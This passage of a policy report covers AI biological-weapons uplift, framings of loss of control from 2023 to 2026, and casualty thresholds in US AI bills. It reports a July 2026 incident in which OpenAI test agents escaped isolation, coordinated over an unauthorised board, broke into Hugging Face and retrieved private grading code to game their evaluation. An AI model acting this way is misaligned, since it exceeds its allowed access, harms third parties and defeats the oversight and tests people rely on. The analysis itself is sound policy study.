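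Anthropic's view of its own strongest models has moved in the other direction. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company judged that the models could help people make known biological and chemical weapons but did not cross its higher threshold, which concerns new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to MCNAIR's review of the public evidence, Anthropic also judged that the later Mythos 5.1 did not cross the higher threshold.

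In September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that states of concern run substantial research of this kind and routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign of an imminent AI-assisted attack. It also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Amodei gave the same interval in 2023. A survey like this measures how widely people accept the scenario and can't independently confirm it.

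A trial from November 2026 shows that the old problems of method persist. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with a rival, Kimi K3, as an aid to novices planning a biological attack on paper. Reflection says that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an extreme outlier and that nothing reached statistical significance. It concludes from this that neither model offers material uplift, but the data as described support a weaker conclusion, that the trial was inconclusive.

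Amodei's forecast can now be roughly assessed, since the two to three years he gave ended in July 2026. He said there was a substantial *risk* that models would fill in all the missing pieces, which is hard to refute. If the test is whether novices could do the work, the pieces were plainly still missing when the laboratory trial took place, at about the two-year mark. No public study has shown a novice getting from a chatbot to a working pathogen. But models have gone from unreliable help with some steps to beating specialists on written tests of laboratory problems, and the company's own assessment has gone from a warning about the future to a statement about a current product. Amodei predicted the direction of change better than critics who thought a chatbot could add nothing to a search engine.

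He and the order may have been less right about who would benefit. The 2023 definition referred to non-experts, and most trials since then have recruited them. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and Anthropic's five cases also point towards trained people with institutional backing. A policy for that threat would focus more on checking who users are and monitoring laboratories and suppliers, and less on whether a model can teach a beginner.

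## Loss of control: from open letters to summits and bills

In 2023, people who feared losing control of AI had less evidence to show governments than people who feared biological weapons. No company could test whether a system that did not yet exist would escape its makers. Campaigners used open letters instead, and in a little over seven months the subject reached an international summit. Politicians had no concrete incident to cite until 2026.

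### Two statements and a speech

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda or take all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, and whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk "loss of control of our civilization". It listed loss of control last, after misinformation and unemployment, and did not define it.

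The footnote on evidence was just as mixed, listing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a study of the jobs that language models might affect, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The critique's authors publicly objected within days. They wrote that the harms of AI come from what companies are doing with it now, and that the letter distracted from those harms by imagining powerful digital minds.

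The second statement, two months later, left out the other worries. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories of its one-sentence warning about extinction included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might "open up discussion". Brevity also made the statement easier to sign, since it asked nothing specific of companies, while the March letter had demanded a pause, new regulators and liability for harm.

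Some critics see this as a corporate strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that executives talked about future catastrophe to distract politicians from documented harms while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. He notes that executives who signed the March letter, including Elon Musk, did not pause, and that official papers on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 never mentioned societal collapse. The timing fits his argument, but he attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, when a non-profit had published it. The March letter also demanded regulators, liability and the tracking of large computing clusters, which would have been an unlikely way to escape regulation. The weaker claim that a company can benefit from a framing it did not invent is easier to defend.

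Von der Leyen (2023) quoted the May statement in full to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address*, but the proposals that followed had little to do with extinction. She wanted the AI Act adopted as soon as possible, a global scientific panel like the one on climate change, and time on European supercomputers for start-ups. The Commission had proposed the Act two years before the statement. She also praised American companies' voluntary commitments, and wanted similar ones in Europe only until the Act came into force. Kayser-Bril complains that this praise came seconds after the warning, but in the published text it comes some way later, after her call to adopt the Act. The warning made the passage more urgent, but the scientific panel is the only proposal it could plausibly have influenced.

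### What the Bletchley summit covered

British officials set the scope of the summit before it opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The UK government's introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited it to misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and to bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that officials justified the narrow scope by pointing to the work already going on elsewhere. This division was sensible for a two-day meeting, but it separated questions that the March letter had asked together, and only the last of them, about loss of control, got a new summit.

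The word "frontier" narrowed the subject further. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that four AI companies had set up an industry body in July and defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. Taken literally, the companies' definition covered no model then available. The British definition addressed this part of his criticism by including models that "match or exceed" the most advanced.

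The Government Office for Science began consulting experts in April and had consulted more than 50 by September, so officials had not simply copied their analysis from the May statement. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, was broader than the event and included sections on jobs, bias and unreliable information. It described two ways people might lose control. In one, they hand over more and more important decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too difficult. In the other, AI systems actively seek influence and resist human control. The paper added that the first would make the second easier.

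The paper set out two requirements for the second route. A system would have to be disposed to reduce human control, either because someone had instructed it to or because it had acquired unintended goals, and it would have to be able to succeed despite countermeasures. In 2023 there was little evidence of that ability. Models could keep up a lie in simple games, and in one online study of 1,500 people, those who wrote with help from a model that favored a particular opinion tended to adopt that opinion. No system could copy itself and keep running on the internet without help. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

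The evidence for the first route was more ordinary and in some ways better. Organisations already relied on recommendation algorithms that promoted extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients, and they kept giving these systems more to do. The discussion paper therefore connected loss of control to the present harms that the summit had left to other forums.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published and the EU and 28 countries agreed to, including the United States and China, leaves out most of this detail. It begins with fairness, privacy, bias and human rights, and calls them "critically important". Its section on frontier AI describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A government could agree to that wording without believing that a machine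 would ever resist human control. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and scenarios in those fields usually involve a human attacker.

According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, participants in the session on loss of control thought that governments might need to restrict some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". They agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but saw too little evidence to rule one out in future. The summit's declaration does not include a pause. It commits its signatories to shared research, evaluation and cooperation, which countries with different views of the risk could all accept. Even so, the UK government's closing statement as chair listed loss of control among the "particularly pressing" dangers, along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability.

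### Who was in the room

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a letter coordinated by Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and Open Rights Group. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) summarises their complaint that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been "marginalised". UNI Global Union, another signatory, quotes a passage that described the summit as a closed-door event preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules.

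The UK government's list of attendees partly supports them. It includes no trade unions, although the March letter had mentioned jobs and the discussion paper had a section on them. Both organisations behind the spring statements attended, as did RAND and Open Philanthropy, but so did the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised the industry for years. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counts 40 industry and related organisations, half of them American, against 46 from academia and civil society on the government's list. Critics attended, but the organisers had fixed the agenda before most of them could speak.

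The guide listed workshops with four partner organisations and online question sessions with officials for people who had not been invited. It said that frontier safety was "not merely a question for academics and technical experts". Members of the public could ask the organisers questions on X, but had no obvious way to add a subject to the programme.

The most prominent objection came from a summit guest, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it was not existential for an old man when he loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or for a young father's family when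 he is imprisoned because a biased facial-recognition system picked him out. She said AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

Tech Policy Press reads Harris's speech as raising the question "safety for whom?" That is a good question, because talk of a threat to all humanity makes it easy to overlook the people AI already harms. But Harris made her point by stretching the meaning of "existential". A wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life, but calling both it and a pandemic existential doesn't help a government that must choose which to prevent. Her argument may also have conceded too much, since it implied that a harm needs that label to deserve attention. The summit's session on AI in society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used the word in the same way when it identified an "existential threat to democracy".

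Harris also did not mention the summit's second subject, loss of control. Both of her catastrophic examples involved people using AI as a weapon, although the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier also included a system that escapes control. Her objection was therefore about how to rank present and future harms, not about whether machines might resist their operators.

### A model that escapes, or a slow handover

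According to a ministerial statement in UK Parliament records, the summit led to a new British AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Neither the institute nor the report settled what loss of control means. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) collects the competing definitions, including those in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's code of practice. The definitions differ on what people lose and on whether a machine has to resist people.

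| Text | What people lose | Must an AI system resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Control of "our civilization" | Not stated |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | Control of important decisions | In one of two routes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Control of one or more systems, with no clear way back | No |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No, though resistance is a listed cause |

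Barrett and colleagues also note a distinction between active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, and passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. A second distinction is between fast and slow loss of control. Two works have developed the slow version in the most detail.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful system quickly overwhelms humanity, with an accumulative one, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that would not threaten civilisation individually. Manipulation reduces trust, weak security exposes infrastructure, and surveillance and economic upheaval make it harder for people to organise a response. The damage builds up until a shock that institutions would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, the harms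 that Harris described are possible early stages of the catastrophe that worried the summit, so the two should be monitored together.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control gradually, without a collapse or any AI disobeying them. Economies and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and they will then have less reason to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. The effects also spread, because wealth from an automated economy can buy political influence, and automated media can make the result seem acceptable. Eventually people may be unable to change course.

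Voters might notice and try to intervene, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their means of doing so would weaken at the same time, since a strike doesn't threaten a firm without workers. This argument works only if AI replaces people in nearly every role, a much stronger condition than heavy job losses in some occupations. It also doesn't settle who gains the power that most people lose. If a few owners of AI companies gain it, the problem is an old one, and the usual remedies are competition law and taxation. Kulveit and colleagues expect that even the owners could lose control in the long run, which is the most speculative step in their argument.

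### Why the sudden version is easier to write into law

A legislature that wants to prevent a model from escaping human control can regulate its developer. It can require the developer to test whether the model copies itself or disables monitoring, forbid release if it does, and make the developer liable for the damage. Loss of control could also happen gradually, as a bank lets a model decide on loans, a ministry automates benefit claims, and a newspaper replaces some of its reporters. Each decision may be lawful and even beneficial. If a million such decisions together leave people powerless, no single decision would be the offence, and a court would have nobody in particular to hold responsible.

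Engineers run into the same difficulty. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety-critical industries that treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst maps who or what gives instructions, what carries them out, and what information comes back, then looks for ways the system could go outside its safe limits even if every part works as designed. The method suits an AI system inside an organisation, and Barrett and colleagues apply it to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say they have not yet fully addressed systems with many AI agents or systems with no single controller, and an economy has no single controller.

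The case for the sudden version is therefore partly practical, because a rule needs an event that an inspector can recognise and an actor who could have prevented it. Critics who want laws to address structural conditions have to say what the law would forbid. Bareis and colleagues are among these critics. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share defined the danger by consciousness, sentience or moral feeling, which no inspector could measure. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is embedded in society. Their sample omits the preprints and forum posts where much of the technical argument takes place, so it may make the field look more mystical than it is. The official definitions are more useful than the ones Bareis and colleagues criticise, because they describe what a system does rather than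 its inner life.

Yet governments do regulate some harms that build up from many small and individually innocent acts, such as pollution and bank instability. They can measure these harms, for example in tonnes of carbon or as a ratio of capital to loans. There is no agreed measure of how much influence people retain over an economy, but legislators can still protect particular decisions. EU data-protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and participants in the Bletchley session on loss of control agreed that some decisions "should not be handed to an AI system". The need for an event and an actor therefore rules out a general law against disempowerment but leaves room for many specific ones. Those laws deal with data, employment or public administration, and politicians seldom count them as protection against loss of control.

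### The break-in of July 2026

By late 2025, the security services were discussing the sudden version of loss of control. The House of Lords Library notes that Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update that October. He called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

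Nine months later, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It has also described a further episode on 19 July, in which five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

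In November 2023 the participants at Bletchley gave three reasons why AI was relatively easy to control: it needed a human to prompt it, it generally failed at long plans, and it could do little in the real world. None of these limits prevented the Hugging Face incident. The incident is strong evidence that AI can meet the second requirement in the British discussion paper, ability, because the agents got past the barriers around them and coordinated in large numbers.

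The evidence about disposition is harder to interpret. Agents that attack an outside company to learn how a test is scored are pursuing a goal their developer did not intend, which is the kind of behaviour the discussion paper warned about. But as far as METR could tell, these agents were not trying to gain lasting power. Investigators also have to infer the agents' motives from their reasoning and messages, which may not reveal all of them. The setting was also unusual because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and an agent given an ordinary task, such as booking travel, might behave quite differently.

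Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI evidently could not direct its agents reliably, which fits the EU wording. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control, but the episode ended soon enough for METR to publish its findings the following month, which suggests that it did not meet this definition. The incident also fits poorly with definitions that refer to "a model", because a large group of agents that shared what they had learned broke into Hugging Face.

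The same facts can also be framed as a company's carelessness. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In this account, the company ran hundreds of capable hacking agents without proper containment. This framing suggests that governments should enforce isolation, monitoring and liability, whereas saying that the agents "went rogue" suggests that they should restrict what developers build. California had a date, a victim and a defendant, which also shows why lawyers prefer sudden events.

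### A warning and a bill

Politicians reacted most visibly in September, to the departure of one researcher. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Jacob Coxon of Anthropic announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct" and added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." The same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, concerned that AI could speed up its own development.

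Democrats led the calls for new rules, and some Republicans joined them, including Ted Cruz. Cruz had attacked RAND's part in the Biden order two years earlier and was now working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters found that the response was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from company staff. However, Coxon's warning cannot have prompted the Senate bill, because Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

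Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further two weeks later with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that greatly surpasses human abilities and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Scripps News). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with any listed "precursor" trait. It has not become law.

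The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, had already published a call in September 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The call has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. Sanders and Casar also proposed a prohibition, but a permanent one. The resemblance suggests that the institute may have helped with the drafting, but does not show this by itself.

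The precursor list is meant to let lawmakers legislate against something that does not exist. If superintelligence would be too dangerous to inspect once built, the law has to apply earlier, to traits that an inspector can find in a weaker system. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2023 when they defined frontier models by the dangers they *could* pose. But the earlier a law applies, the more systems it catches that are useful. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Supporters could answer that today's AI has already attacked another company's computers. But a trait such as the ability to find software flaws also makes a model valuable to people who defend networks, and a ban on traits cannot easily distinguish the two uses. In November Casar said that a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement,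 in which AI builds better AI. Recursive self-improvement would be easier to defend as a precursor, but AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, so the law would have to define where assistance ends and self-improvement begins.

Incidents have clearly changed the debate, but they do not yet determine the framing by themselves. In 2023 a sceptic could say that no AI system had ever acted against its operators outside an experiment. By September 2026 a company was asking for regulation after its own agents had done so. The break-in happened in July, but the broad political reaction came only when an insider described his fears, and the boldest bill targets a superintelligence that nobody has built. The break-in supports rules on containment, monitoring and incident reporting more directly than it supports a permanent ban, which still depends on the argument that more capable systems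 will behave worse and that people will be unable to stop them.

Incidents also draw more attention to agents that escape than to gradual disempowerment. A break-in produces logs, a victim and a lawsuit, but a ministry that slowly loses the ability to make decisions without its software leaves investigators nothing to examine. If legislators now wait for incidents before they act, they will hear a lot about the first danger and very little about the second, regardless of which is greater.

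## How many deaths make a catastrophe: thresholds in US bills

American legislators have mostly defined catastrophes by a number of casualties and a sum of money. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had drafted with the same figures, and critics accused the company of deciding how many people could die before the government was allowed to act.

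The bills cover only certain kinds of events, so many large harms fall outside them regardless of size. Although the thresholds got most of the attention, fewer cases depend on them than one would expect.

### What each text counts

The earliest of these definitions comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023. The policy dealt with large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures were illustrations, and they bound only Anthropic.

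State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 brought the idea of uplift into a Californian bill in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version that depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that it could be used to cause listed harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without it. The version that the legislature passed in August used a looser phrase, "caused or materially enabled". Its list of critical harms began with CBRN weapons that cause mass casualties, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* sets out. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little supervision, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass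 casualties". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, not because of the level of harm it set.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with a tighter definition. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the stated level of harm in "a single incident". The model must also be doing one of the following:

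- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 1047 covered a model that only gave precise instructions for a cyberattack. Under SB 53, a $2 billion attack by a gang that closely directs a model is not legally a catastrophe unless the model escapes the gang's control. The law also excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, and lawful federal government activity. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage either, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill. A stock-market crash could therefore erase a trillion dollars without meeting the law's billion-dollar threshold.

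The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Before the signing, MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, suggested that Governor Kathy Hochul might request amendments to bring the bill closer to California's. She did, and signed it that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite much of it. The amended act has California's figure of 50 and its single-incident rule.

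Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft would let the federal government block a model only if a risk was foreseeable and imminent, met California's threshold, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53's list of risks also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion.

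| Text | Level of harm | Kinds of event | Causal link | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Any large-scale devastation | Model directly causes it; would not have happened otherwise | Not stated |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | CBRN weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a poorly supervised model; comparable grave harms | Caused or materially enabled | No |
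| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | CBRN weapons; crimes by an unsupervised model | Caused or materially enabled | No |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and some crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | Materially contributes | Yes |
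| Anthropic draft, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control | Foreseeable and imminent risk from the model | Probably, if it follows SB 53 |

All of these levels are far below the ones that researchers on global catastrophe use, including those in a survey of experts.

### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In the first, 60 people die after someone releases a pathogen with a model's help. In the second, workers lose $5 billion in wages over a year because of AI. In the third, a biased system wrongly ends benefits for a million people. In the fourth, 200 people die in separate incidents linked to chatbots.

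| Text | 60 deaths, one pathogen release | $5 billion in lost wages | Benefits wrongly ended for a million people | 200 separate deaths linked to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | No: too few deaths | No: too small a loss | No: too small a loss | No: too few deaths |
| SB 1047 | Probably: depends on "mass casualties" | No: wrong kind of event | No: wrong kind of event | Arguable: no single-incident rule, but needs a crime |
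| RAISE Act as passed | No, on deaths alone: under 100 | No: wrong kind of event | No: wrong kind of event | Arguable, for the same reason |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Yes | No: wrong kind of event | No: wrong kind of event | No: not a single incident |
| Anthropic draft | Only if officials could show beforehand that the risk was imminent | No: wrong kind of event | No: wrong kind of event | No: wrong kind of event |

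The difference between the state laws' death thresholds matters only in the pathogen case, and even there it matters less than it seems to. An outbreak that killed 60 people would leave many others seriously ill, so if illness counts as injury, deaths and injuries together would probably reach 100 as well. The causal clause could be harder to settle, because much of the measured uplift may be help with finding existing information. A developer could argue that SB 53's exclusion for public information applied because its model had only repeated what was in the literature. The state could reply that no journal contains advice tailored to one person's failed experiments. Anthropic's 2023 wording is stricter still, because it excludes any attacker who could have succeeded without the model.

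The lost wages are at least five times the dollar threshold in any of the state bills, but nobody has built a weapon, committed a crime or lost control of a model. The loss also builds up over a year, and future pay may not count as property.

The list of events excludes the benefits case, although its losses could arguably count as more than $1 billion in property damage. If a million people lose a little over $1,000 each, the total passes $1 billion, and the US Supreme Court has treated welfare entitlements as a kind of property since 1970. The software that a benefits agency uses to check claims may also be far too small to be a frontier model, in which case none of the state texts would apply to it, however many people it harmed.

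The single-incident rule has its clearest effect on the chatbot deaths. If a chatbot had encouraged 200 suicides, California's attorney general could have argued under SB 1047 that each encouragement would be a crime if a person did it, and that 200 deaths amount to mass casualties. The argument might have failed, but the bill did not rule it out. SB 53's rule suits explosions and epidemics, but it counts each chatbot death as a separate incident, so a product that kills a few people every week would never reach the threshold.

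Other laws can still cover some of the excluded harms. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft leaves state child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, and those are obvious ways to address chatbot deaths and biased decisions about benefits. An existing law that covers the lost wages is harder to find. The June 2026 framework on which Anthropic based its draft treats job losses separately and calls on Congress and the states to overhaul unemployment insurance (Quartz, 2026).

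The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 probably falls outside California's definition. Evading a developer's control is on SB 53's list, but nobody died and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. OpenAI might not even have had to report it as a "critical safety incident". Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so lawyers could dispute whether that exception applies. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That was a reasonable concession to companies worried about paperwork,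 but it means that the state may not hear about a near miss.

### Where the numbers came from

None of the drafters appears to have published a calculation behind the 50-death threshold. The $500 million threshold was already in an early version of SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. In an analysis of SB 53 from about July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, but by September the death threshold was 50.

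This reduction is odd because almost everything else in the bill became weaker over the same summer. The committee's September analysis lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue level at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the lower casualty figure. That change may have been an easy concession to the bill's supporters, since a lower number adds little to companies' burden if all they have to do is publish an assessment.

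Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, gives the most plausible general account of the thresholds. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he describes them as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. After California settled on 50, the number became a convention that other drafters had good reasons to copy and did not have to defend again. MultiState says matching laws would help answer the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules, and Anthropic says it took its draft's threshold directly from Californian law.

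The threshold's death and dollar figures are roughly consistent. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, which makes 50 deaths worth about $700 million. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that the draft puts a price on human life, but much ordinary safety regulation does the same.

### The same number in a stronger law

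Encode, an advocacy group, was one of the three sponsors of SB 53, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Anthropic's draft, which has the same figures, made him "viscerally angry" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). These positions are consistent because the two bills use the figures for different purposes. In SB 53, the level of harm determines which risks a large developer has to assess, publish and report, so the public learns less if it is set too high. In Anthropic's draft, it determines when the government may stop a model, and an official who expected 40 deaths could not do so.

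TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) makes the same objection as a joke, remarking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. Any fixed threshold is open to this objection. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, replies that setting a threshold for using one power does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable, and that a test a court can enforce is better than voluntary principles. He still thinks that companies that write their own rules tend to set requirements they can meet. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

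California's legislators chose the figure of 50 before Anthropic used it, so the accusation that a company chose the number is literally wrong. But Anthropic attached the figure to a power to halt models and added the word "imminent", whereas SB 53 requires only a material risk. Officials can test whether a model is able to help with a pathogen, but they would rarely know that someone was about to use that ability. The word "imminent" is therefore likely to exclude more cases than the figure of 50.

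The procedure is demanding too. Hashim explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the models. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so he thinks blocking a model would probably become harder than it is now. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures good.

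Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), a Chinese business commentary, observes that no publicly disclosed AI accident has met the draft's conditions. The law could still be useful without such a precedent, because the test concerns harm that is about to happen. Huxiu also complains that the draft leaves out job losses, deepfakes and discrimination, but so does SB 53.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that the threshold came directly from existing Californian standards, did not free companies from liability, and did not restrict the government's other tools. He added that it was probably "time to re-evaluate thresholds". The threshold does come from Californian standards, which answers the charge of inventing a number. It does not itself restrict the government's other tools, but the draft as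 a whole may, since Stanciuc reports a clause that bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino said that national security powers and export controls would remain, and promised clearer wording on what states could still do.

He also compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz objects that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. That argument is strong if officials are usually right about which models are dangerous, but if they are often wrong, or use the power to punish a company they dislike, the court is the part of the draft most worth keeping. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously and accepts a quick court challenge, but only after the model is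 offline.

In a 2024 letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a LessWrong discussion, Anthropic wanted California to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" and not to enforce rules before any harm. Two years later it proposed that a court could act before the harm, provided the harm was close. On 7 December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account makes a calculated attempt to set the threshold less likely, but it is uncomfortable that a proposed limit on federal power reached Congress this way.

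### A duty of care, and where the bills stand

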